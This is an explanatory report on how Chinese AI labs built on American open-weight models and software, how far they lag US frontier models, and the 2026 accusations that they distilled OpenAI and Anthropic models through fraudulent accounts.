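In August 2025, the same month that OpenAI released gpt-oss, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a model built on it. OpenAI had published gpt-oss in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Of the nine models in the laboratory's InternVL3.5 series, eight use language models from Alibaba's Qwen3, and InternVL3.5-20B-A4B uses the smaller gpt-oss. The laboratory used the language models' weights as well as their designs, then trained the whole series further on about 250 billion tokens of text and image data, updating every weight. The image encoder in the gpt-oss version also came from an OpenAI model, CLIP, which the laboratory had trained to imitate a larger encoder of its own.

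Chinese developers needed the gpt-oss weights less than they had needed LLaMA's in 2023, because Qwen was now available and had been trained on far more Chinese text. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) reports that the smaller gpt-oss model scored 28% on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, and the larger one 20%. These scores are hard to believe, because guessing gives 25%. The larger model does about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini on reasoning tests, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), so it should beat chance in Chinese. The testing software may have failed to read some of its answers.

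Alibaba's cloud division used gpt-oss's outputs rather than its weights. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 448,000 examples built from the larger gpt-oss model's answers. They favored answers that had a high probability under gpt-oss and a low one under the Qwen3 model, because the Qwen3 model learned the most from these. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see these probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models usually reveal few or none of them.

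The team also varied how much randomness gpt-oss used in writing the answers. More varied answers were harder for the small model to imitate, but in a test with 50,000 mathematics examples they raised its score on a 2025 American mathematics competition by 4.2 points. The team therefore trained the model on predictable answers first and varied ones later. The finished model scored 83.3% on the competition. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using the outputs of its closed models to develop competing ones, but the licence for gpt-oss has no such rule.

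## Which American software do Chinese labs train and serve models with?

Most Chinese labs that describe their software report using free tools that began in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia wrote the main training tools. University researchers, mostly at Stanford and Berkeley, wrote the best-known fast attention code and two popular programs for serving models to users. OpenAI wrote Triton, a language for programming graphics chips. Chinese developers now make important contributions to this software. China Telecom has also trained large models with Huawei's alternative software.

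### Fitting a model onto the chips

Nearly all these tools run on top of PyTorch, which Meta released in 2017. A developer writes the calculation a network performs, and PyTorch works out how the loss depends on each weight. Suppose a tiny network has one weight w, predicts wx and has the loss (wx − y)². With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5, the loss is 1 and PyTorch computes a gradient of 4, so a small increase in w raises the loss by about four times as much. Training therefore lowers w. PyTorch computes these gradients for billions of weights at once, usually on Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming software.

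A model takes up far more memory in training than in use. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper, counts what the usual training method stores. Each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimiser, which calculates how much to change each weight, stores a more precise copy of the weight and running averages of the gradient and its square, at 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 112 GB before it processes any text, more than the 80 GB on each of the A800 chips that Baichuan used.

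Labs use many chips anyway, to get through the text faster. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds all 16 bytes for every weight, works on its own share of the text, and averages its gradients with the others. With 64 chips, the same numbers sit in memory 64 times. ZeRO divides them up instead, and a chip fetches what it lacks from the others. It has three stages, and for a 7-billion-weight model on 64 chips they work out as follows:

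| What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip | Data sent between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 112 GB | 1× |
| The optimiser's numbers | 29.3 GB | 1× |
| The gradients too | 15.5 GB | 1× |
| The weights too | 1.75 GB | 1.5× |

Microsoft released ZeRO, a three-stage method for reducing the memory each chip needs in training, in its DeepSpeed library. None of the stages reduces the memory needed for intermediate results. 01.AI used the first stage to train Yi. Baichuan divided the optimiser's numbers among all its chips but divided the weights only in some layers. Yang and colleagues explain that this was because the last stage, which divides the weights, adds traffic between chips that becomes a serious bottleneck with thousands of them.

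Nvidia's Megatron library splits the calculation inside each layer across chips. A feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If two chips each held half the rows of the first matrix, each would compute only part of every sum. If those parts were 3 and −2, and the function set negative numbers to zero, the right answer would be 1, but applying the function to each part first would give 3 + 0 = 3. The chips would therefore have to exchange their results before applying the function.

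In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) avoided this by giving each chip half the columns of the first matrix, so that every number it computes is already complete. They split the second matrix by rows, and the chips add up their results once, at the end of the block. In attention, each chip takes some of the heads. They trained a model with 8.3 billion weights on 512 chips, and each chip ran at 76% of the speed it reached on its own. Megatron needed only a few changes to ordinary PyTorch code, whereas developers had to rewrite their models to use Google's existing software for splitting layers.

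These exchanges happen in every layer, so Megatron's method needs very fast links between chips. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to split a 40-billion-weight model across two servers, the chips ran at less than 5% of their peak speed. 01.AI and Baichuan both split models this way only within a single server.

Labs usually combine the two methods. At 16 bytes per weight, Yi-34B needs about 544 GB, or 68 GB per chip if a machine with eight chips holds one copy. If 64 such machines also divide up the optimiser's numbers, each chip needs about 18 GB, which leaves plenty of room for the text being processed. 01.AI wrote its own training framework around these techniques. For fine-tuning, *Yi* describes a scheduler that can run one model in Megatron and another in DeepSpeed within the same job.

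Baichuan's 180 trillion operations a second per A800 came to about 58% of the chip's theoretical maximum. Nvidia's 2019 run reached about 23%. The chips were different, so better software can't explain the whole difference, but a lab with a limited supply of chips had good reason to care how much of each chip's capacity it used.

### Attention with less memory traffic

A graphics chip has a large main memory and a small, faster one beside its processors. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory delivers up to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory delivers about 19 but holds only 192 KB per processor. Ordinary attention code writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes the result and reads that back too. The processors are idle for much of this time.

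Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, a paper mainly from Stanford, never write the table to main memory at all. Their program goes through the keys and values in blocks and keeps running totals. Take the earlier example of "it" attending to "dog", "ball" and "it", with scaled scores of 1, 2 and 0 and values of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (2, 2):

| After reading | Total of e^score | Total of e^score × value |
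|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2.72 | (0, 27.2) |
| "ball" | 10.11 | (73.9, 27.2) |
| "it" | 11.11 | (75.9, 29.2) |

Dividing the last total by 11.11 gives (6.8, 2.6), the same result as calculating all the shares at once. The real program also tracks the highest score so far and rescales the totals to it, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large to store.

This cut memory traffic for a mid-sized GPT-2 from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The arithmetic increased by 13%, because the program recalculates the scores when it needs them for the gradients instead of storing them. Many earlier attempts to speed up attention had approximated it, which reduced the arithmetic but often saved no time.

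Alibaba trained its first Qwen models with FlashAttention, as Bai and colleagues report, and 01.AI used it for Yi. FlashAttention matters most for long texts. 01.AI kept full attention when it extended Yi to 200,000 tokens. At that length, the score table for a single head has 40 billion entries and would fill the 80 GB memory of an A800, so 01.AI could hardly have kept full attention without FlashAttention or something very similar.

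Baichuan computed attention with xFormers, Meta's library of Transformer components, which implements a method that Google researchers had described in 2021. Baichuan's 13-billion-weight model adjusts every attention score according to the distance between the tokens, and xFormers could apply such adjustments efficiently. Yang and colleagues remark that FlashAttention was then better suited to rotary embeddings. A lab that relies on free code therefore has some reason to copy the designs that the code handles best, which may partly explain why so many Chinese models of 2023 looked alike.

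Dao and colleagues wrote FlashAttention in CUDA, where the programmer has to direct thousands of small threads and move data between the GPU's memories by hand. Triton is easier because the programmer describes what should happen to a block of numbers in Python-like code, and the compiler arranges the threads and most of the memory. Philippe Tillet began Triton as a doctoral student at Harvard, and OpenAI released it in 2021 after he joined. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code, so a lab can depend on Triton without writing any itself.

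### Serving many users at once

A chatbot keeps the keys and values of every conversation in a memory cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. For OPT-13B, a Meta model from 2022, the cache takes 800 KB per token. On a chip with 40 GB of memory, the model's weights leave about 12 GB for the cache, enough for about 15,000 tokens.

Earlier serving software reserved memory for the longest answer a user might get. With space for 2,048 tokens reserved per conversation, only seven conversations fit in memory, even if most stopped after 500 tokens. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory in such systems held real tokens.

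PagedAttention, developed mainly at Berkeley, solves this by copying the way operating systems manage memory. It cuts the cache into small blocks, puts them wherever there is space, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which conversation. A conversation gets a new block only when it has filled the last one, so nearly 30 of those 500-token conversations would fit. vLLM, the free program built on PagedAttention, handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems without making users wait longer. Several answers to the same prompt can also share the prompt's blocks, which is useful in methods like GRPO, where a model answers each question many times.

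PagedAttention requires developers to rewrite attention code so that it can find blocks scattered around the memory, and the rewritten code can be slower. *vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) reports that vLLM's own attention code was up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2, and that adding paging to FlashAttention-2 slowed its reading of prompts by up to 37%. The paper proposes letting the chip's built-in memory management find the blocks instead.

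01.AI used PagedAttention to serve Yi and compressed the key-value cache to 8 bits per number. The compressed weights of Yi-34B leave about 7 GB free on a 24 GB gaming card, enough to cache about 57,000 tokens at 123 KB each.

Many conversations begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. Suppose the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and 100 users each ask a 50-token question. Software that reprocesses the instructions for every user processes 105,000 tokens. *SGLang* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere, describes a program that processes the instructions once and keeps their cache, reducing the total to 6,000. The program arranges stored texts in a tree that branches where they begin to differ, and deletes the least recently used branches when memory runs out. It ran up to 6.4 times faster than its competitors,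 including vLLM, but the tests included tasks with a lot of repeated text, and the tree doesn't speed up requests that share no text.

| Tool | Where it began | Chinese labs that have named it or its method |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | DeepSeek |
| xFormers | Meta | Baichuan |
| DeepSpeed (ZeRO) | Microsoft | 01.AI, Baichuan, DeepSeek |
| Megatron | Nvidia | 01.AI, Moonshot |
| Triton | Harvard, then OpenAI | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
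| FlashAttention | Mainly Stanford | Alibaba, 01.AI |
| vLLM (PagedAttention) | Mainly Berkeley | 01.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| SGLang | Stanford and Berkeley, with Shanghai Jiao Tong | Zhipu |

### What DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu use

In April 2025, DeepSeek wrote that its training framework relied on PyTorch and that its serving engine had started as a copy of vLLM that it had since heavily modified. Moonshot's January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5 describes a system that switches the same chips between Megatron for training and vLLM for generating answers.

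By 2026 DeepSeek had replaced more of the American software. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a serving framework that keeps the cache of shared prompts on disk, for the same purpose as SGLang's tree. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's chip programs in TileLang, a language that does much the same job as Triton and came largely from Peking University. DeepSeek still used a form of ZeRO, but had to modify it for its new optimiser, Muon. Muon needs a whole weight matrix at once, so it doesn't work with ZeRO's usual method of splitting weights into equal slices.

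In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu thanks the developers of vLLM, SGLang and Hugging Face for help around the model's launch, along with those of xLLM, a serving program from the Chinese retailer JD.com. This doesn't show which software Zhipu used to train the model. Zhipu's free reinforcement-learning program, slime, is better evidence of its usual software, since it uses Megatron for training and SGLang to generate answers.

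### Chinese contributions to the shared tools

ByteDance's verl has become one of the standard programs for reinforcement learning. It runs on PyTorch and uses Megatron, vLLM or SGLang for much of the work. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, explains that a model in training alternates between writing answers and learning from them, and that each step works best with the weights spread over the chips differently. verl rearranges the weights at every switch without storing a second copy. Berkeley researchers used it in early 2025 for TinyZero, a small reproduction of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

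In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of the programs it used for V3 and R1. FlashMLA computes attention with DeepSeek's compressed keys and values, DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, and DeepEP moves tokens between chips in mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek credits FlashAttention and an Nvidia library in its documentation as the inspiration for FlashMLA, so when the developers of vLLM and SGLang, both American projects, soon built on DeepSeek's programs, they were partly using its adaptation of earlier American work.

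Some developers' ties to China make it even harder to call these projects simply American. Kaichao You became one of vLLM's main maintainers while a doctoral student at Tsinghua, and SGLang had a contributor in Shanghai from the start.

### How far has Chinese software replaced American tools?

Fully replacing American software requires substitutes at several layers. Huawei has CANN, which does for its Ascend chips what CUDA does for Nvidia's, and MindSpore, a framework that takes the place of PyTorch. Baidu has had its own framework, PaddlePaddle, since 2016.

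China Telecom has gone furthest in replacing American software. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which it wrote with Huawei, covers models with 105 billion to more than a trillion weights, all trained entirely on Ascend chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites media reports that the company's next model, the 285-billion-weight Xing4.1-Preview, used 8,192 Ascend chips and Huawei's MindSpore software from start to finish. So Chinese software can handle a large training run, although Huawei's engineers worked on both projects and other labs might find it harder.

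Moving to Ascend takes a lot of work. The TeleChat3 team had to check that the numerical results of individual operations and whole runs agreed across different hardware. For Xing4.1, engineers also changed the model's architecture to suit the chips.

Other labs have moved at least some training to Chinese chips. Chi and Xu report that ByteDance did this for its Seed-OSS models and Meituan for LongCat-2.0, which used a cluster of 50,000 chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend machines. In June, however, Shen's *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (2026) still described labs as "experimenting" with the earlier phases of training on Chinese chips. Labs that use Chinese chips can still use American software. Huawei offers an adapter that lets PyTorch run on Ascend, and it contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM so that vLLM can run on Ascend too.

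Serving software is changing quickly. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) notes that developers had long tuned their serving software for CUDA and left Huawei to catch up. According to *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (Uko, 2026), the two companies released a set of free Ascend programming tools in October 2026, including support for TileLang. Two months later DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its program for serving models on Ascend. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, half of all answers began within 277 milliseconds. That speed probably depends on reusing stored prompts, but it shows that DeepSeek can run a commercial service without Nvidia's chips or CUDA.

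Some of the substitutes still depend on American projects. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops FlagOS, which lets the same model run on 35 kinds of chip from 21 makers, and wrote FlagOS's library of basic operations in Triton. Baidu trained ERNIE 4.5, its 2025 family of open-weight models, with PaddlePaddle, but also published the weights in a PyTorch version.

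## How fast did Chinese labs match closed models, and by what means?

Since 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept the weights of their best models private and published little about how they trained them. Chinese labs have still usually matched these models within about a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months from 2023 to around the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

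### How Epoch AI measures the lag

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous writer scaling01 explains that it relies on item response theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. The usual formula is

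expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 27%, and one with a capability of 155 should score 73%. Epoch's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

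Epoch measures the lag on a given day as the time since an American model first scored more than one point above the best Chinese model released by that day. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5, so by this rule K2.6 was five months behind. The lag then grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a better model.

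Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. The best open models are mostly Chinese, but this doesn't mean that the Chinese lag had fallen from seven months to four, because Epoch used a more lenient test. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs when Epoch resampled the benchmark data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. Its earlier estimate for open models, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its own comparison the gap had grown slightly.

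Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models.

Each month of lag also now means a larger gap in capability. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. A seven-month lag is therefore a gap of about 8 points, up from 3.5 at the old pace.

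### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few weeks many people thought China had caught up. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a web design ranking based on human votes, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce notes that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. Analysts in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks".

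K3 did much worse on other tests. It solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks.

Scaling01 measured K3's lag with two indexes and got very different answers. The index from the testing company Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 is good at. Epoch's index takes more account of difficulty, and K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead made an overall judgement in *On Kimi K3*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested DeepSeek V4 that spring on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained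 on. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives the newest estimate.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 with leading US models | About 8 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 with earlier US models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch's index | Kimi K3 with earlier US models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
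| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 with the closed frontier | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models with their competitors | Up to 9 months |

Five or six months is probably the best estimate of K3's lag behind closed models at its release. The lowest estimates come from a narrow set of tests, which are also the easiest for a lab to train for.

All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese ones are now. Scaling01 also projected that, if Moonshot kept improving at the same rate, it would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced that model in April.

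### GPT-4 took 14 months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training data, computation and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained first to predict the next token and then with RLHF. It also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, so competitors knew that scaling laws still held at that size.

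By Epoch's count, the first Chinese model to beat GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, after the longest lag in its data. The date is uncertain by a few months because Epoch's range for the original GPT-4's score runs from about 119 to 130 points, and the best Chinese models were then gaining more than a point a month.

Secrecy may have caused some of the delay, but a shortage of computation also contributed. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 34 times as many as Yi-34B. Chinese labs later needed much less, and in December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by about seven points using less than a sixth of the computation. By then DeepSeek had better methods and data than OpenAI had used in 2022, and there is no sign that it needed OpenAI's unpublished details. A few of those details circulated anyway. Scaling01 gives GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion weights, a widely repeated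 figure that OpenAI has not confirmed.

### o1 took four to six months

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the models to reason at length before answering, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think. But it didn't disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it scored answers. It published a few full examples of the model's reasoning but otherwise showed users only summaries, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

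DeepSeek released R1, which showed the same kind of reasoning as OpenAI's o1 models, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview and less than seven weeks after the full o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1. On Epoch's broader index, which covers many tests, R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. DeepSeek's update of 28 May 2025, between five and six months after the full o1, was the first version of R1 to come within a point of o1 on that index.

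DeepSeek published much of what OpenAI had kept secret, including the training algorithm it used, GRPO, and the rules for scoring answers. At each of 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero, the version that learned without example answers, answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its answers grew longer during training without any instruction to do so, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

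### How could DeepSeek do it so quickly?

OpenAI's announcement didn't disclose the method, but it showed other labs that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning worked, and its charts suggested that more training and longer answers would both help. Chinese labs responded quickly. DeepSeek previewed R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and Alibaba released its reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview eight days later. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released the full R1.

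But ten weeks is very little time to build a reasoning model from nothing. DeepSeek had described GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had already used it to make a model better at mathematics. It was probably working on reasoning when OpenAI's announcement confirmed that the approach was worth far more computation. Parallel research and OpenAI's hints both seem to have mattered, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much each contributed.

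Hired talent is a weaker explanation for R1. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The best-known moves from American labs came after R1. Yonghui Wu left Google for ByteDance in early 2025, and Shunyu Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. These researchers may have helped with later models, since they know which experiments failed as well as which worked.

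The remaining explanation, distillation, has caused by far the most argument.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The developer usually discards bad answers before training. This is automatic and takes little effort where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics.

Suppose a teacher model continues "The bridge is made of" with "steel" 60% of the time, "stone" 30% and "wood" 10%. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train a student model to match all three probabilities. Someone with access only to a closed chatbot sees the single word "steel" and would have to pay for many more answers to estimate the probabilities. A developer can also use the teacher to judge the student's own answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

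The method can be very effective. The small R1 model that DeepSeek made this way from Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%.

Distillation has limits, though. The student still needs a good base model, and it learns mainly the skills covered by the lab's prompts. If the teacher's developer hides the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, the training data contains the solutions but not the dead ends and corrections that led to them. A lab also can't copy a model that it can't use yet, so a lab that relies on distillation alone will always be somewhat behind.

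### Did DeepSeek distil OpenAI's models?

Days after R1 came out, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence of it.

DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained V3-Base, the base model behind R1, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding any synthetic data. It had noticed, however, that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model might have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included such answers in the last phase of this training. When *Nature* reviewed the paper, DeepSeek also told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

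Outsiders can't inspect the training data, but some of DeepSeek's results support its account. R1-Zero reached 77.9% in the mathematics competition without any fine-tuning on example answers. When DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples for R1, the model scored only 59.0% at that stage, and later training brought the score back up. So copied answers can't explain most of R1's mathematical ability, unless they were already in the base model. V3 came out little more than three months after o1-preview, so o1's answers can hardly have made up much of V3's training text. Answers from older OpenAI models may well have helped, as they probably did for any model trained on web text collected in 2024.

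None of this rules out distillation in other parts of DeepSeek's work, such as ordinary conversation or coding. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected model outputs.

### The accusations of 2026

Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that labs routinely apply to their own models, but objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China. None of them had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

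If the average answer had 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to train a base model but a huge amount for fine-tuning, with 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used for its small R1 models. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes just over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is about 1% of the total, so Anthropic's evidence is much more about Moonshot and MiniMax than DeepSeek.

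The US government took up the issue in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in a memo to share information about distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate defences, as Security Management reported. A State Department cable then named the same three Chinese companies, according to TechRadar. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren doubted that the plan would frighten China's labs.

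In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.ai) to the list. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. SecureWorld quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

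China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. Chen and Li (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

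American officials objected mainly to fake accounts and broken terms of service, while the Chinese ministry defended distillation, which the Americans also accept as a legitimate technique. Neither government addressed how much it had improved the Chinese models. Anthropic later raised its count to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The evidence also comes from the companies' own records, and both companies have a commercial interest in limiting Chinese competition, though this doesn't make the records wrong.

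### What Reuters found in 300 documents

Chinese researchers have described some of their distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

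In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in Chinese and English and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. o1-preview had come out only two months earlier, so Chinese researchers were training models on o1's answers well before R1 existed. But the researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

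Reuters describes two later cases. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training small Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They then trained a smaller model on the plans to organise such work itself.

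A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation lets developers who are short of computing power get repeated use out of one expensive query. The Chinese government encourages the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models.

These papers prove that Chinese groups, including one at Alibaba, trained models on OpenAI's outputs, but they describe small or specialised projects and don't show what went into the flagship models.

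### What the lag shows about causes

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The size of the lag doesn't show how much distillation contributed, because it reflects everything that speeds Chinese labs up or slows them down. A lab with few chips and a lot of distillation could have the same lag as a lab with more chips and no distillation.

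It isn't clear how much the gap has narrowed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 also found Chinese labs improving faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. On Epoch's index, however, Anthropic was improving fastest, at 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), compared with 16 for Zhipu and about 14 each for OpenAI and Moonshot. Scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of the Chinese progress, but also suggests that catching up is easier than leading and that labs can train for the best-known tests.

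Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 and a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, so Moonshot could have used those two models only in the last stage of K3's training, if at all. It had plenty of time to collect answers from older models. However, release dates are a poor guide to when a lab first had a capability. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

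A model's strengths and weaknesses may reveal more about how it was built than its average lag does. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at writing cyberattacks than at other tasks. If American models often refuse such requests, there would be few answers to copy. But Moonshot may simply have focused on the coding that customers pay for.

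A better test would be whether the Chinese lag grows if US companies succeed in blocking distillation. If it does, that would suggest distillation had been important. Ahmed's estimate of a lag of up to nine months may be an early sign of this, but he lists export controls as well as the crackdown on distillation among the pressures. In November 2026 Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China, so even a clear rise in the lag would be hard to attribute to either policy alone.

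## What did Chinese labs take from Anthropic?

Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model, and it generally doesn't publish the research that makes its models more capable. Several Chinese labs allegedly collected Claude's answers without permission. Most of the other things Chinese developers took from Anthropic were freely available: a method of training models with written principles, a dataset of human preferences, and a standard for connecting models to other software.

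### What Anthropic publishes and withholds

In its March 2023 statement of views, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks of any sort, for example by making them more efficient or improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Anthropic mostly withholds this research so as not to speed up AI progress. Research on "alignment capabilities" develops ways to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, such as RLHF. "Alignment science" tests whether these methods work and studies what goes on inside a network. Anthropic publishes safety research of the last two kinds.

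Read literally, the policy would have stopped Anthropic from publishing something like GRPO, DeepSeek's cheaper form of reinforcement learning.

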